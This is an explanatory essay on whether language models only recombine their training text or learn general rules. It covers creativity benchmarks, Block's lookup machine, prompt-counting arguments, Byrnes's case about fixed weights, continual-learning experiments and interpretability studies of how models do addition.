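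Nearly all of Heninger's examples are of transforming, and so is Masley's, since negative numbers break the rule that nobody can take five from three. But giving up a rule to see what happens is itself an old move, which the training text describes many times, so these examples don't show that models can only combine and perhaps explore. A model that applied this move to a rule nobody had questioned would, in a sense, be both recombining and transforming. The harder part is probably choosing which rule to give up and recognising that the result is worth keeping.

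*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) divides combining into association, analogy and blending. Analogy largely overlaps with the ability to reuse known parts and rules in new arrangements, while blending overlaps with it least, because a blend can have features that neither source had.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) based a mathematics test, *OMEGA*, on Boden's kinds of creativity. They used 40 programs to generate problems, trained models on some, and tested the models on others that differed in a controlled way.

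For exploring, a model practised counting the rectangles one can form from the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then had to do it for a twelve-sided figure. For combining, it practised finding the highest common factor of whole numbers, such as 329 for 21,385 and 2,961, and separately practised finding the roots of polynomials. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

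x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x³ − 1)(x² + 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² − 4)(x² + 1).

Once they are in factors, anyone who understands what a common factor is can see that the answer is x² + 1.

For transforming, the practice problems asked how many five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. The usual method is to count the words with three, two and one c's separately, which gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The test problem asked for the number of words of length n made from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Counting case by case is impractical here, but it is easy to subtract the words that aren't allowed from the total. There would be 3ⁿ words with no limit on copies, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

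After training, the models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, were notably better at exploring, only a little better at combining, and hardly better at transforming. The weak result for combining is some evidence against Heninger's view that networks excel at recombination, and against the view that recombining is the easy part.

The test by Sun and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they controlled what the models practised but not what they had read earlier. Common factors of polynomials appear in ordinary algebra textbooks, which the models may have read. Failures don't always show that a model lacks the method, either. When the researchers gave the leading models of mid-2025 harder and harder problems, scores fell almost to zero, but some models had found the right answer early and then abandoned it, and others tended to avoid tedious calculations. Current models are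 much better than these, so the test's design is now more useful than its scores.

### Block's machine and judging by behaviour

Block's machine is the purest example of the opposite extreme from transforming, a system that combines nothing and only looks things up. It finds each of its replies in a stock of recorded conversations. Block designed it to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", which includes remarks the other person could have typed but didn't. The machine has that capacity in full but has no intelligence. Block concluded that no amount of sensible behaviour, actual or possible, is enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces the behaviour also matters.

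In a footnote, Block says his machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. It would be just as stupid, he says, if its recordings had come together by cosmic accident and echoed nobody. His argument therefore doesn't support dismissing language models just because they echo human writing. By his standard, tracing every part of a model's answer to a human author wouldn't settle whether the model is intelligent, since that depends on what it did with the parts. He wished he could say more about how rich the processing has to be, but suggested only that it might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

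The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block was unmoved. His opponents had made a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one logically possible counterexample refutes a claim of that kind, whether or not it would fit in the universe.

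Block also looked for ways to shrink the machine. It could store conversations as a branching tree, so that shared openings are recorded only once, or keep to the 850 words of Basic English. It could also imitate a bored person who is barely listening, or use tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which responded to any mention of a father by asking what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block conceded that such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of conversations to store, but thought they might postpone it long enough for the machine to match an ordinary person for an hour.

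The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the definition by requiring a system to respond sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block replied that this already gives up on judging by behaviour alone, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition could give the wrong results. His machine might pass if a system only has to postpone the exponential growth, and people might fail if a system has to avoid it altogether.

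Size matters a great deal, though, to anyone judging a real system. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allows for as many as 10²⁰ bits of conversation before one person decides that another is conscious. A table of every such conversation would be finite, so no law of computability prevents a program from passing for human, but the table would be much too large for the observable universe. Aaronson reports that others had responded to similar thought experiments by arguing that if a *compact* program passed, the natural explanation for its small size would be that it contains abstract concepts and ways of learning and reasoning. He was reluctant to say whether that would make it a mind. But the argument restores much of the value of behaviour as evidence, because enough good answers over a wide enough range can rule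 out the table, even though they can't logically prove intelligence.

### Counting prompts

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of different prompts of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

Large training sets now contain roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens. At most one 20-token passage can start at each token, so even a set of 10¹⁴ tokens contains at most one in 10⁸⁰ of the possible 20-token prompts. Based on these numbers, it seems that almost everything people type must be new.

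That argument is too hasty, because nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ prompts are gibberish that no one will ever type, such as a comma followed by nineteen fragments of unrelated words. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) counts 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words by allowing any of 10,000 words in each place, and nearly all of those are gibberish too. Miller's figure for grammatical sentences is around 64 orders of magnitude lower than the count of prompts, and Block's guess for sensible ones is another fifteen orders lower.

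If there are 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, as Block guesses, a training set of 10¹⁴ tokens has room for about 5 × 10¹² of them at 20 tokens each, or one in every 200. If people can phrase each request in 1,000 ways, the 10¹⁵ sentences amount to 10¹² requests, and the training set has room for all of them. People also make some requests far more often than others. Block's guess may be wildly wrong, but by these counts a store of answers might cover most short, ordinary questions.

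A system that retrieves stored replies soon runs out of space as the details multiply. If a cover letter depends on the applicant's present trade, the trade they want to join, their reason for moving and one fact about their life, and each has 1,000 possibilities, there are 10¹² different letters. At 300 tokens each, they would take up 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens, three times the size of the largest training set. Conversations multiply in the same way. With only ten distinct things to say at each turn, there are 10²⁰ possible conversations after 20 turns, a million times the number of tokens in that set. The system could save space by ignoring most of what was said earlier, but then it would go wrong whenever somebody referred back to it.

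The weights could not hold all the training text word for word. Millière and Buckner report that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion weights and trained on two trillion tokens, or about 29 tokens per weight. Chollet told Patel that models have to compress because they have a limited number of weights, so they mostly store reusable pieces of programs and express new ones in terms of old ones. He agreed that this gives them some ability to generalise, but thought it was very limited.

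### Testing combinations that nobody has written

One can also count combinations of skills, such as using a metaphor or spotting a false cause. With 1,000 skills, there are about 1.7 × 10⁸ combinations of three and 8.3 × 10¹² combinations of five. A training set of 10¹³ tokens has about 60,000 tokens for each combination of three, so it could easily contain examples of them all, but it has barely one token for each combination of five.

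The raw count is again misleading, because a passage that uses ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, and skills that suit each other, like the rhetorical devices in a political speech, often appear together. To know whether a combination is new, one needs to know how common its parts are.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is a test built around this idea. The researchers took 101 skills that have Wikipedia entries, so that every model would know them, and 100 uncommon topics such as sewing and duelling. They picked a topic and a few skills at random and asked a model for a short, sensible passage that used them all. One request was for three sentences on duelling that included a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote about a duellist who called his fight a dance with steel and his victory as certain as a falling object.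 He reasoned that he must be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and said that only uneven ground could defeat him. The answer was four sentences long, but GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check. When the researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves, they took over seven minutes on each.

GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 36% of those of five and 29% of those of six. The scores fell to 12% for five and 8% for six when the researchers removed the most common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill outright. They then estimated how much of this a model could have copied. If an average skill appears in a share *s* of sentences, an average topic in a share *t*, and the training text has *L* sentences, then copying can account for a score of at most about

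sᵏ × t × L

on combinations of *k* skills. From a public collection of web text they estimated s at 0.0144, t at 0.0022 and L at 5 × 10¹⁰. The formula gives about 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. So at least two-fifths of GPT-4's successes with five skills were new combinations, and nearly all of its successes with six.

The result for six skills is fairly robust, but it isn't the guarantee that the researchers called it. The formula assumes that skills are independent of one another, which Yu and colleagues could check only for pairs. GPT-4 did much of the grading, although the researchers checked samples. OpenAI has kept GPT-4's training text secret, so the estimate of L may be too low. If the real text was ten times as large, copying could explain the whole score for five skills but only about an eighth of the score for six. If it was a hundred times as large, copying could explain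 both scores.

The test grew out of a 2023 theory by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, who also helped create the test. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the theory assumes that each piece of text draws on a random handful of basic skills. A model that gets better at predicting text in general must therefore get better at both single skills and combinations of them, including combinations it has never seen. Roughly, a model ten times larger should manage combinations of twice as many skills. With 1,000 skills, going from two to four multiplies the number of combinations by about 80,000, so no realistic growth in the training text could supply an example of each. The theory doesn't have to specify what combining skills involves, which is convenient but also its main weakness, because real writers don't choose their skills at random.

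Later work suggests that combining skills is itself a skill that models can learn. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes training smaller models on passages that used one, two or three skills. The passages with two or three skills made the models better at combining four or five, and the models also improved with skills that the researchers had left out of this extra training. A year later, Sun and colleagues found much less improvement in mathematics, but they had trained their models on each skill separately, without examples of how to combine them. Combining skills is also harder in mathematics, because the methods in a proof have to fit together exactly, whereas a paragraph can contain a metaphor and a syllogism that are only loosely connected.

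A supporter of the coverage argument can accept all these results, because the skills were familiar and so was the general task of fitting several requirements into a few sentences. GPT-4's duellist combines old parts in a new way, and whether producing him took any intelligence depends on the rule that combined them.

### How general the rules are

Stored answers can't be the whole explanation, because there would be far too many to store. A model that can handle long and detailed requests must be using some rules to build answers from parts. Those rules could range from putting a new name on an old cover letter to working out what an employer values and looking for signs of it in whatever the applicant has done. Both recombine existing material, but only the second would be much use to someone whose trade didn't exist when the model was trained.

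Choi proposes an exact definition of the difference. A system *memorises* if its description must grow as it gives more answers, and it *knows* a subject if a description of fixed length keeps producing correct, independent answers without limit. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot supply 13 × 12. Each row added to the table takes more paper, whereas the rules of long multiplication fit on one page and work for numbers of any size.

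Under this definition, a circuit that adds 32-digit binary numbers computes addition without knowing it, because it needs more parts to add longer numbers. Choi accepts this consequence, which is surprising because the circuit never makes a mistake within its range. Few people would call it a memoriser either. Much of what a language model does may be similar, relying on rules that work far beyond the examples it learned from but eventually fail. People's rules also have limits, and hardly anyone can multiply two 30-digit numbers without paper.

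The two sides could therefore agree that models recombine, and even that people do, and still disagree about how broadly the models' rules apply. The coverage argument holds only if the rules fail on text only slightly different from the training text, while Goedecke's reply holds only if they apply about as broadly as human rules. Counting prompts cannot settle this, because a narrow rule and a broad one can produce the same letter to the bell foundry, so researchers have to examine the rules that models have learned.

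## The view that fixed weights rule out new knowledge

A fixed model keeps the rules it had when its training ended, however general they are, whereas people keep revising theirs all their lives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, based an argument on this difference in 2026. He thinks that language models understand a great deal, and in some depth, rather than merely fetching templates, but that nearly all of this understanding entered their weights during training. He doubts that a fixed model could go on to build a new body of knowledge in which each idea depends on other new ideas.

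### A learner and its imitator

Byrnes begins with programs that plainly do learn. One is the deep Q-network, which researchers at DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari video games. It starts with random weights, so at first it plays hopelessly. For each situation on the screen, it estimates how many points every possible move will eventually bring. After a move, it compares its estimate with

r + γ × (its highest estimate for the next situation),

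where r is the number of points it has just won and γ is a number slightly below one, which makes distant points count for less. It then adjusts its weights to bring the estimate closer to this figure. After millions of adjustments it plays well, although nobody ever showed it a good game.

Suppose that a transformer, the kind of neural network inside nearly every language model, trains on a record of a Q-network's first million moves at the game Breakout. It learns to predict each next move, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. With its weights then frozen, the transformer may well play as the Q-network did by the end of the record. But if the Q-network continued for another ten million moves, it might discover strategies that appear nowhere in the record, and Byrnes doesn't believe the frozen transformer would discover them too.

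His reason is that the Q-network stores what it learns in its weights, while the frozen imitator can store it only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading the context. To match the Q-network, the imitator would have to use those activations to run a second learning program, with its own network and its own rule for adjusting it, through millions of steps. An ideal imitator that could try every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's learning rule. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, only the programs a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, and Byrnes thinks no setting we could find in practice would reproduce the Q-network's learning. He concludes that the only practical way to find out what the Q-network would know after millions of steps is to run the steps and change the weights.

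Byrnes makes the same point about a typical person, Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate his learning during that month, or not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years on a field absent from the training text.

### The sealed datacentre and the unread textbook

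Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and has suggested that longer contexts might be enough to give models continual learning. Byrnes asks what would happen if somebody sealed such a datacentre for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses with a virtual world to live in would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. To judge whether fixed language models could do that, he imagines giving a model, in its context, a giant textbook of a science wildly different from anything in its training text. He asks whether the model could understand, criticise and extend that science, and answers "absolutely not". Models that can't build on a new science even with a textbook are unlikely to invent several in a sealed datacentre.

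Byrnes later gave a testable version of this view. Someone would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training text, train a model on the rest, and put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. Almost every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar idea to another, and nobody can make sense of eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A student can understand page 300 because her brain has changed over the weeks she spent reading the earlier pages, whereas the model's weights stay fixed as it reads.

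Byrnes says he is not concluding that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open how much of a current model's ability comes from imitation, and whether a system that updates its weights during use might succeed. In discussion, he extended his claim about fixed weights to models trained by reinforcement learning, since they too have only activations to work with once their weights are frozen.

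Byrnes's argument doesn't rule out every kind of new knowledge, either. A chess program whose weights never change can still find a winning move that nobody has played, because it can search without changing its weights. A fixed model might likewise prove an open conjecture by a long chain of reasoning from known ideas. Byrnes's claim is about new concepts that build on one another over a long time. He allows that models might one day match what his sealed geniuses could do in a single minute.

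### Frozen skills and moving targets

Yarrow's essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), originally titled *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, makes a blunter case. Yarrow shares Chollet's view that intelligence means learning quickly from little data, and takes as an example AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. After imitating records of human games, AlphaStar played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. For comparison, Yarrow supposes that a professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which is a deliberate and enormous overestimate:

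35 × 16/24 ≈ 23 years, and 60,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 2,600.

On these figures people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast.

The comparison shows that AlphaStar acquired its skill slowly, but some trained systems can learn new things quickly. A language model already trained on trillions of words can often learn a made-up word from a couple of examples in its context. Learning slowly is also a different fault from being unable to learn. A program that kept adjusting its weights during use, but needed thousands of years of play for each improvement, would avoid Byrnes's objection and still fail Yarrow's test.

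Yarrow is more convincing on what happens after training. The top league has only about 1,000 players worldwide, and some of them suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because players kept meeting it and learned to beat it. Yarrow would therefore favour the program in a match of five games but the human in a hundred games over a month. The evidence is anecdotal, but it makes sense that a human who keeps learning will eventually find the weaknesses of a fixed program.

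Yarrow also asked why, out of trillions of tokens, no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would change this. The claim held for about six months, until an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. Yarrow had conflated learning efficiently with being able to reach new insights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay about what current systems lack, separates the two: a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model can still reach new insights in it.

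### Learning without changing a weight

Byrnes's argument depends on how much learning a model can do with activations alone. It can certainly do some. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a transformer can imitate a weight update while its own weights stay the same. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to find a weight w such that y = wx. Gradient descent, the usual training method, shifts w in whatever direction reduces the error. Starting from zero, one step of size η gives

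w = η × Σ xᵢyᵢ,

so the prediction for a new number x is

wx = η × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

A network can compute the right-hand side without storing w. Transformers use an operation called attention, which compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and collects information from them. A simplified form can multiply the new x by each earlier xᵢ, then add up the yᵢ weighted by those products. If the context contains 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and the new x is 4, a step of size 1/5 gives (3 × 4 + 6 × 8)/5 = 12, which is correct. Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on problems like this learned to do nearly the same calculation, and that extra layers could carry out extra steps.

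A network with 100 layers can perform roughly 100 such steps per run, whereas the Q-network needed millions. The model can perform more by writing, because each token it writes becomes input for the next run. Writing 10,000 tokens would give it up to 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 layers of computation in sequence. But results from the deep layers can reach the shallow layers of the next run only through the token just written, and a choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 16 bits.

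Byrnes doesn't think writing notes helps a model learn new concepts. He argues that the notes are just more pages of textbook, and that a reader who couldn't follow the textbook won't follow the notes either. One critic replied that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations it can absorb quickly, and to try another when one fails. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this.

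Linear algebra may be a slightly weak example for Byrnes, because much of it reduces to arithmetic. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which is three times (1, 1), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. A model that knew only how to multiply and add could follow the definition line by line, note the result and use it later, which would get it through the textbook exercises. It is harder to say whether the model could go beyond the textbook, since a mathematician who proves something new usually has many of these ideas in mind at once. When Byrnes proposed the experiment, he said that nobody had done it. The closest result so far is that models trained on old text have learned to write some simple Python, a programming language much newer than that text, from examples in the context.

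### Trying to copy a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already tried something much like Byrnes's thought experiment in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded many reinforcement-learning agents as each improved at its own task, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from a history long enough to include several attempts. Then they froze its weights and gave it new tasks. In one set, an agent in a dark room of 9 × 9 squares has to find the one rewarded square. The frozen transformer wandered at first, but after several attempts it went more or less straight to the square, and it improved faster than the agents it had copied.

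The model had certainly learned something without changing its weights, but people disagree about what. The researchers believed they had distilled the learning algorithm itself. Byrnes considers this misleading, because the new tasks were so much like the old ones. A simple fixed rule of searching until a square gives a reward and then returning to it would produce the same improvement. In a new room, the model would only have to learn which of 81 squares gives the reward, which is about 6 bits of information (log₂ 81). A Q-network that masters Breakout from scratch has learned far more than that.

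Byrnes suggested a better check for experiments of this kind, which is to end the training record while the teacher is still mediocre and see whether the frozen student goes on to outperform everything in that record. One reader thought a later paper had shown this, but after an exchange with Byrnes he agreed that he had misread the graph. Another reader trained a small network to copy a standard rule for choosing among slot machines. Its training runs were only 50 pulls long, yet it kept learning up to the hundredth pull. So a fixed network can copy a learning rule and run it for longer than it saw in training, at least when the rule only has to keep a count and an average for each machine. Developing a new science would require it to keep track of far more.

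### A language from a grammar book

The rare language Patel mentioned to Chollet is Kalamang, spoken in western New Guinea. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) introduced the translation test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, and chose Kalamang because it has almost no presence online. With the grammar, a word list and some sample translations in its context, Gemini 1.5 translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The model's weights were fixed, yet it seemed to have read and understood a textbook on an unfamiliar subject.

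In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book improved the translations. Like most grammars, it contains both explanations of the rules and example sentences with translations. They separated the two and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. A small conventional translation program trained on the same sentences did about as well as the language model.

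The finding fits Byrnes's view, since matching a new sentence to similar ones requires much less understanding than applying a system of rules. It isn't conclusive, though. The training text is full of grammars of other languages, so the models already had the concepts used in the explanations, and their failure to use the explanations can't be a failure to learn new concepts. The models were also from 2024 and answered without much step-by-step reasoning. People usually have to work through an unfamiliar grammar rule slowly, and current models can do more of that.

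### Writing new knowledge into the weights

If lasting knowledge has to go into the weights, an obvious remedy is to keep updating them. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they used either the same statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it and drew out its consequences. They then asked the model new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

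Models trained on repeated statements could often recite a fact but not use it. The share of their answers that stated the relevant fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that was strictly correct, compared with a gap of 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. They also forgot earlier facts. After training on the twentieth fact, they correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. Forgetting depended mostly on how the model learned the later facts. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more. Regardless of how it had learned the first fact, it correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about that fact if the later ten came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% if they came as varied examples.

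The model retained traces of the forgotten facts. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically still kept 69% of the increase in log-probability it had gained from training. Over two-thirds of the model's wrong answers contained something from a later fact, so it seems to have been retrieving the wrong fact. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference between the two methods may come from how much each changed the weights. Repeating one sentence changed them more, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting.

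Even with the better method, the model's score on an unrelated set of questions fell from 81% to 62% after twenty facts. With each invented fact back in the context, the same model answered 77% of the harder questions about it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that context was the more reliable place for facts that a model must combine or keep. This conclusion about separate facts is nearly the opposite of what Byrnes believes about concepts. But the Zorvathine example doesn't test his belief, because a model that has never heard of Zorvathine already understands metal, melting and cold.

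Different kinds of change also seem to need different kinds of update. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. When the model had to learn to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions, the best method was a form of self-distillation. This method trains a model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version, and the model finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions gained almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

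The ranking of methods changed when the task was to learn facts that Wikipedia had recently revised. Rewriting the instructions now produced the largest gains, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on facts that had stayed the same. Self-distillation did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because staying close to the model's old beliefs made them harder to correct. Reinforcement learning handled the revised facts better than the other methods that change weights. But it got worse when the task was to predict share prices from company reports, where the signal is weak and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a good one. These results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the rankings may not carry over to larger models. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a set of tests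 on news, changes to software and users' changing histories. On these tests, systems that looked information up and systems that trained on it both had trouble with tasks such as replacing outdated beliefs and combining new facts with old ones.

Ordinary training is also too slow to repeat for every document a user brings. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to read a document and produce the weight change directly. To keep the change small, the network uses LoRA, which builds a large table of changes by multiplying two thin ones. For a table of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, two tables eight numbers wide need 2 × 8 × 1,000 = 16,000 numbers instead of a million. On a reading test, a model of about two billion weights with the document only in its weights reached 82.5% of the score it got with the document in its context. The update took less than a second,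 while a conventional method took more than 100 seconds and scored lower.

Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, did something similar with a model of 284 billion weights. Given the true text up to each point, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the next tokens in documents that were no longer in its context, compared with 63.4% before the weight change. This measures recall of the wording, which doesn't necessarily show that the model understood the documents.

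These systems don't answer Byrnes's objection. He said the work behind *Doc-to-LoRA* wasn't what he meant by continual learning. In both systems, the second network produces weights from the frozen model's activations as that model reads the document. If the model couldn't understand a linear algebra textbook, the second network would have only the activations from that confused reading to work from. Changing the weights is therefore not enough unless the change improves the model's understanding, so that it can read the next chapter better than it could have before.

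*What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies this as the area where language models are weakest. Forgetting has become less severe as models have grown; otherwise, later stages of training would undo earlier ones. But a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. A list of twenty invented facts can't show whether a model does the same, because knowing one fact, such as how the fictional Zorvathine melts, doesn't help it learn the next.

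### Notes, retraining and what still counts as fixed

An agent that keeps notes still contains a fixed model, because only its context changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says this makes harmful material easier to remove, because anyone can delete a document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

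The agent as a whole can still learn, just as a computer with an unchanging processor and enough memory can run any program, including one that learns. Byrnes grants that a language model could do anything through its context in this trivial sense, by carrying out a program's instructions without understanding what the program does. An agent with access to a computer could even write the code to train a new network while its own weights stayed the same. So fixed weights don't limit, in principle, what the whole system can learn. In practice, the limit depends on how well the model can use its notes each time it reads them.

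Notes help in some cases. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, agents worked through chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, where one step might create a label and the next rename it. A running file of advice from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step chains, every agent's success rate was near zero, with or without notes.

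Retraining makes the word "fixed" harder to apply. One reader of Byrnes's work imagined a million copies of a model each gaining a week of experience, all of which is used to train the model's successor a month later. Human knowledge has mostly grown this way too, with each generation teaching the next. Each version of the model would be fixed, but later versions would be trained on what earlier ones discovered. The coverage argument applies only to a single version, so it doesn't settle what a series of them could achieve.

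If developers choose which results to train on, they deserve some of the credit for what the series learns. If the loop runs without people, Byrnes would count it as real continual learning. He doubts that it would produce useful new concepts, but admits that time will tell. When a reader mentioned the recent success of a system for proving theorems, he replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks whether proofs are correct, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without such a program. This matters because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but can't tell whether the definitions were worth making. A loop that trains on whatever Lean accepts could collect true theorems indefinitely, but would still need another way to recognise a concept as useful as the matrix.

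## Stored answers or general procedures inside the model

Whether a fixed model can cope with an unfamiliar science depends on what training has put into its weights. Researchers can't determine this from its scores, so they have examined the numbers inside models as they run and searched training text for documents that influenced particular answers. Much of this work concerns addition, because its right answers are undisputed and there are several quite different ways to reach them.

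### Three ways to add

A language model could easily store a table of sums for every pair of whole numbers below 100, which has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. A model that had memorised half of them would get those right and could only guess at the others. For pairs of ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 10²⁰ entries, so no model could store it.

The model could instead use a collection of partial rules. One rule might be that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives an answer ending in 5. That rule covers 200 of the 10,000 sums but gives only the last digit of each, so the model also needs rules about the rough size of the answer. Such a model would get many unseen sums right, and its mistakes would cluster where its rules are weak or conflict.

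The third possibility is a full algorithm, such as the school method of adding each column and carrying. It should work as well on unseen sums as on familiar ones, and keep working on longer numbers until they are too long for the model to process.

### How a small network stopped memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported that small networks sometimes begin to get unseen examples right long after they have memorised their training examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside one such network. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network quickly got these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the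 training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, which a table of the training sums could not achieve.

The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

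and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is uncomfortably close. The network uses five values and adds the scores, and no wrong answer does that well on all five. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Deleting the other frequencies slightly improved it.

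The network gradually developed a general method while its score on unseen sums was still low. The score improved suddenly later, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. For a while, the network contained both the memorised answers and the general method, but the method could not be detected from the test score.

Other small networks have learned full procedures. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained one to add ordinary numbers of several digits and verified its whole method, including the rare cases. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a network that used the same rotation mechanism for plain sums and for longer problems in which it first had to pick out the numbers to add. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work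 in which a change of training settings led to a different mechanism for the same task. Unlike these small networks, a language model has to learn addition alongside everything else, from text that mostly isn't about sums.

### Arithmetic in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, do arithmetic. They ran a model on one problem, replaced some of its internal values with those from another problem, and checked whether the answer changed. They traced the answers to a small share of the units in the later layers, about 200 per layer. Most of these units followed a recognisable partial rule. For 226 − 68, for example, one unit responded because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and made every answer in that range slightly more likely. The combined effects of many such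 units produced 158.

To test the explanation, the researchers switched off all the units for one kind of rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model made mistakes because the relevant units gave the right answer too little support, not because there were too few of them. The problems it got wrong had more relevant units on average than the ones it got right. In the one model whose training history the researchers could follow, the rules built up gradually, with no sign of a sudden switch from another method.

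Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and concluded that the models add by rotation. The models represent each number as a point on a kind of spiral, which combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers with a straight line for overall size. In one of the models, GPT-J, copying over only the spiral had about 86% of the effect of copying over everything the model held about the number.

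Neither result fits a plain table of stored answers, and the two accounts may be partly compatible. A number's last digit determines its position on the circle of ten, so a rule about last digits could be one way of reading the spiral. But GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums below 100 right, so if it has an algorithm, it carries it out unreliably.

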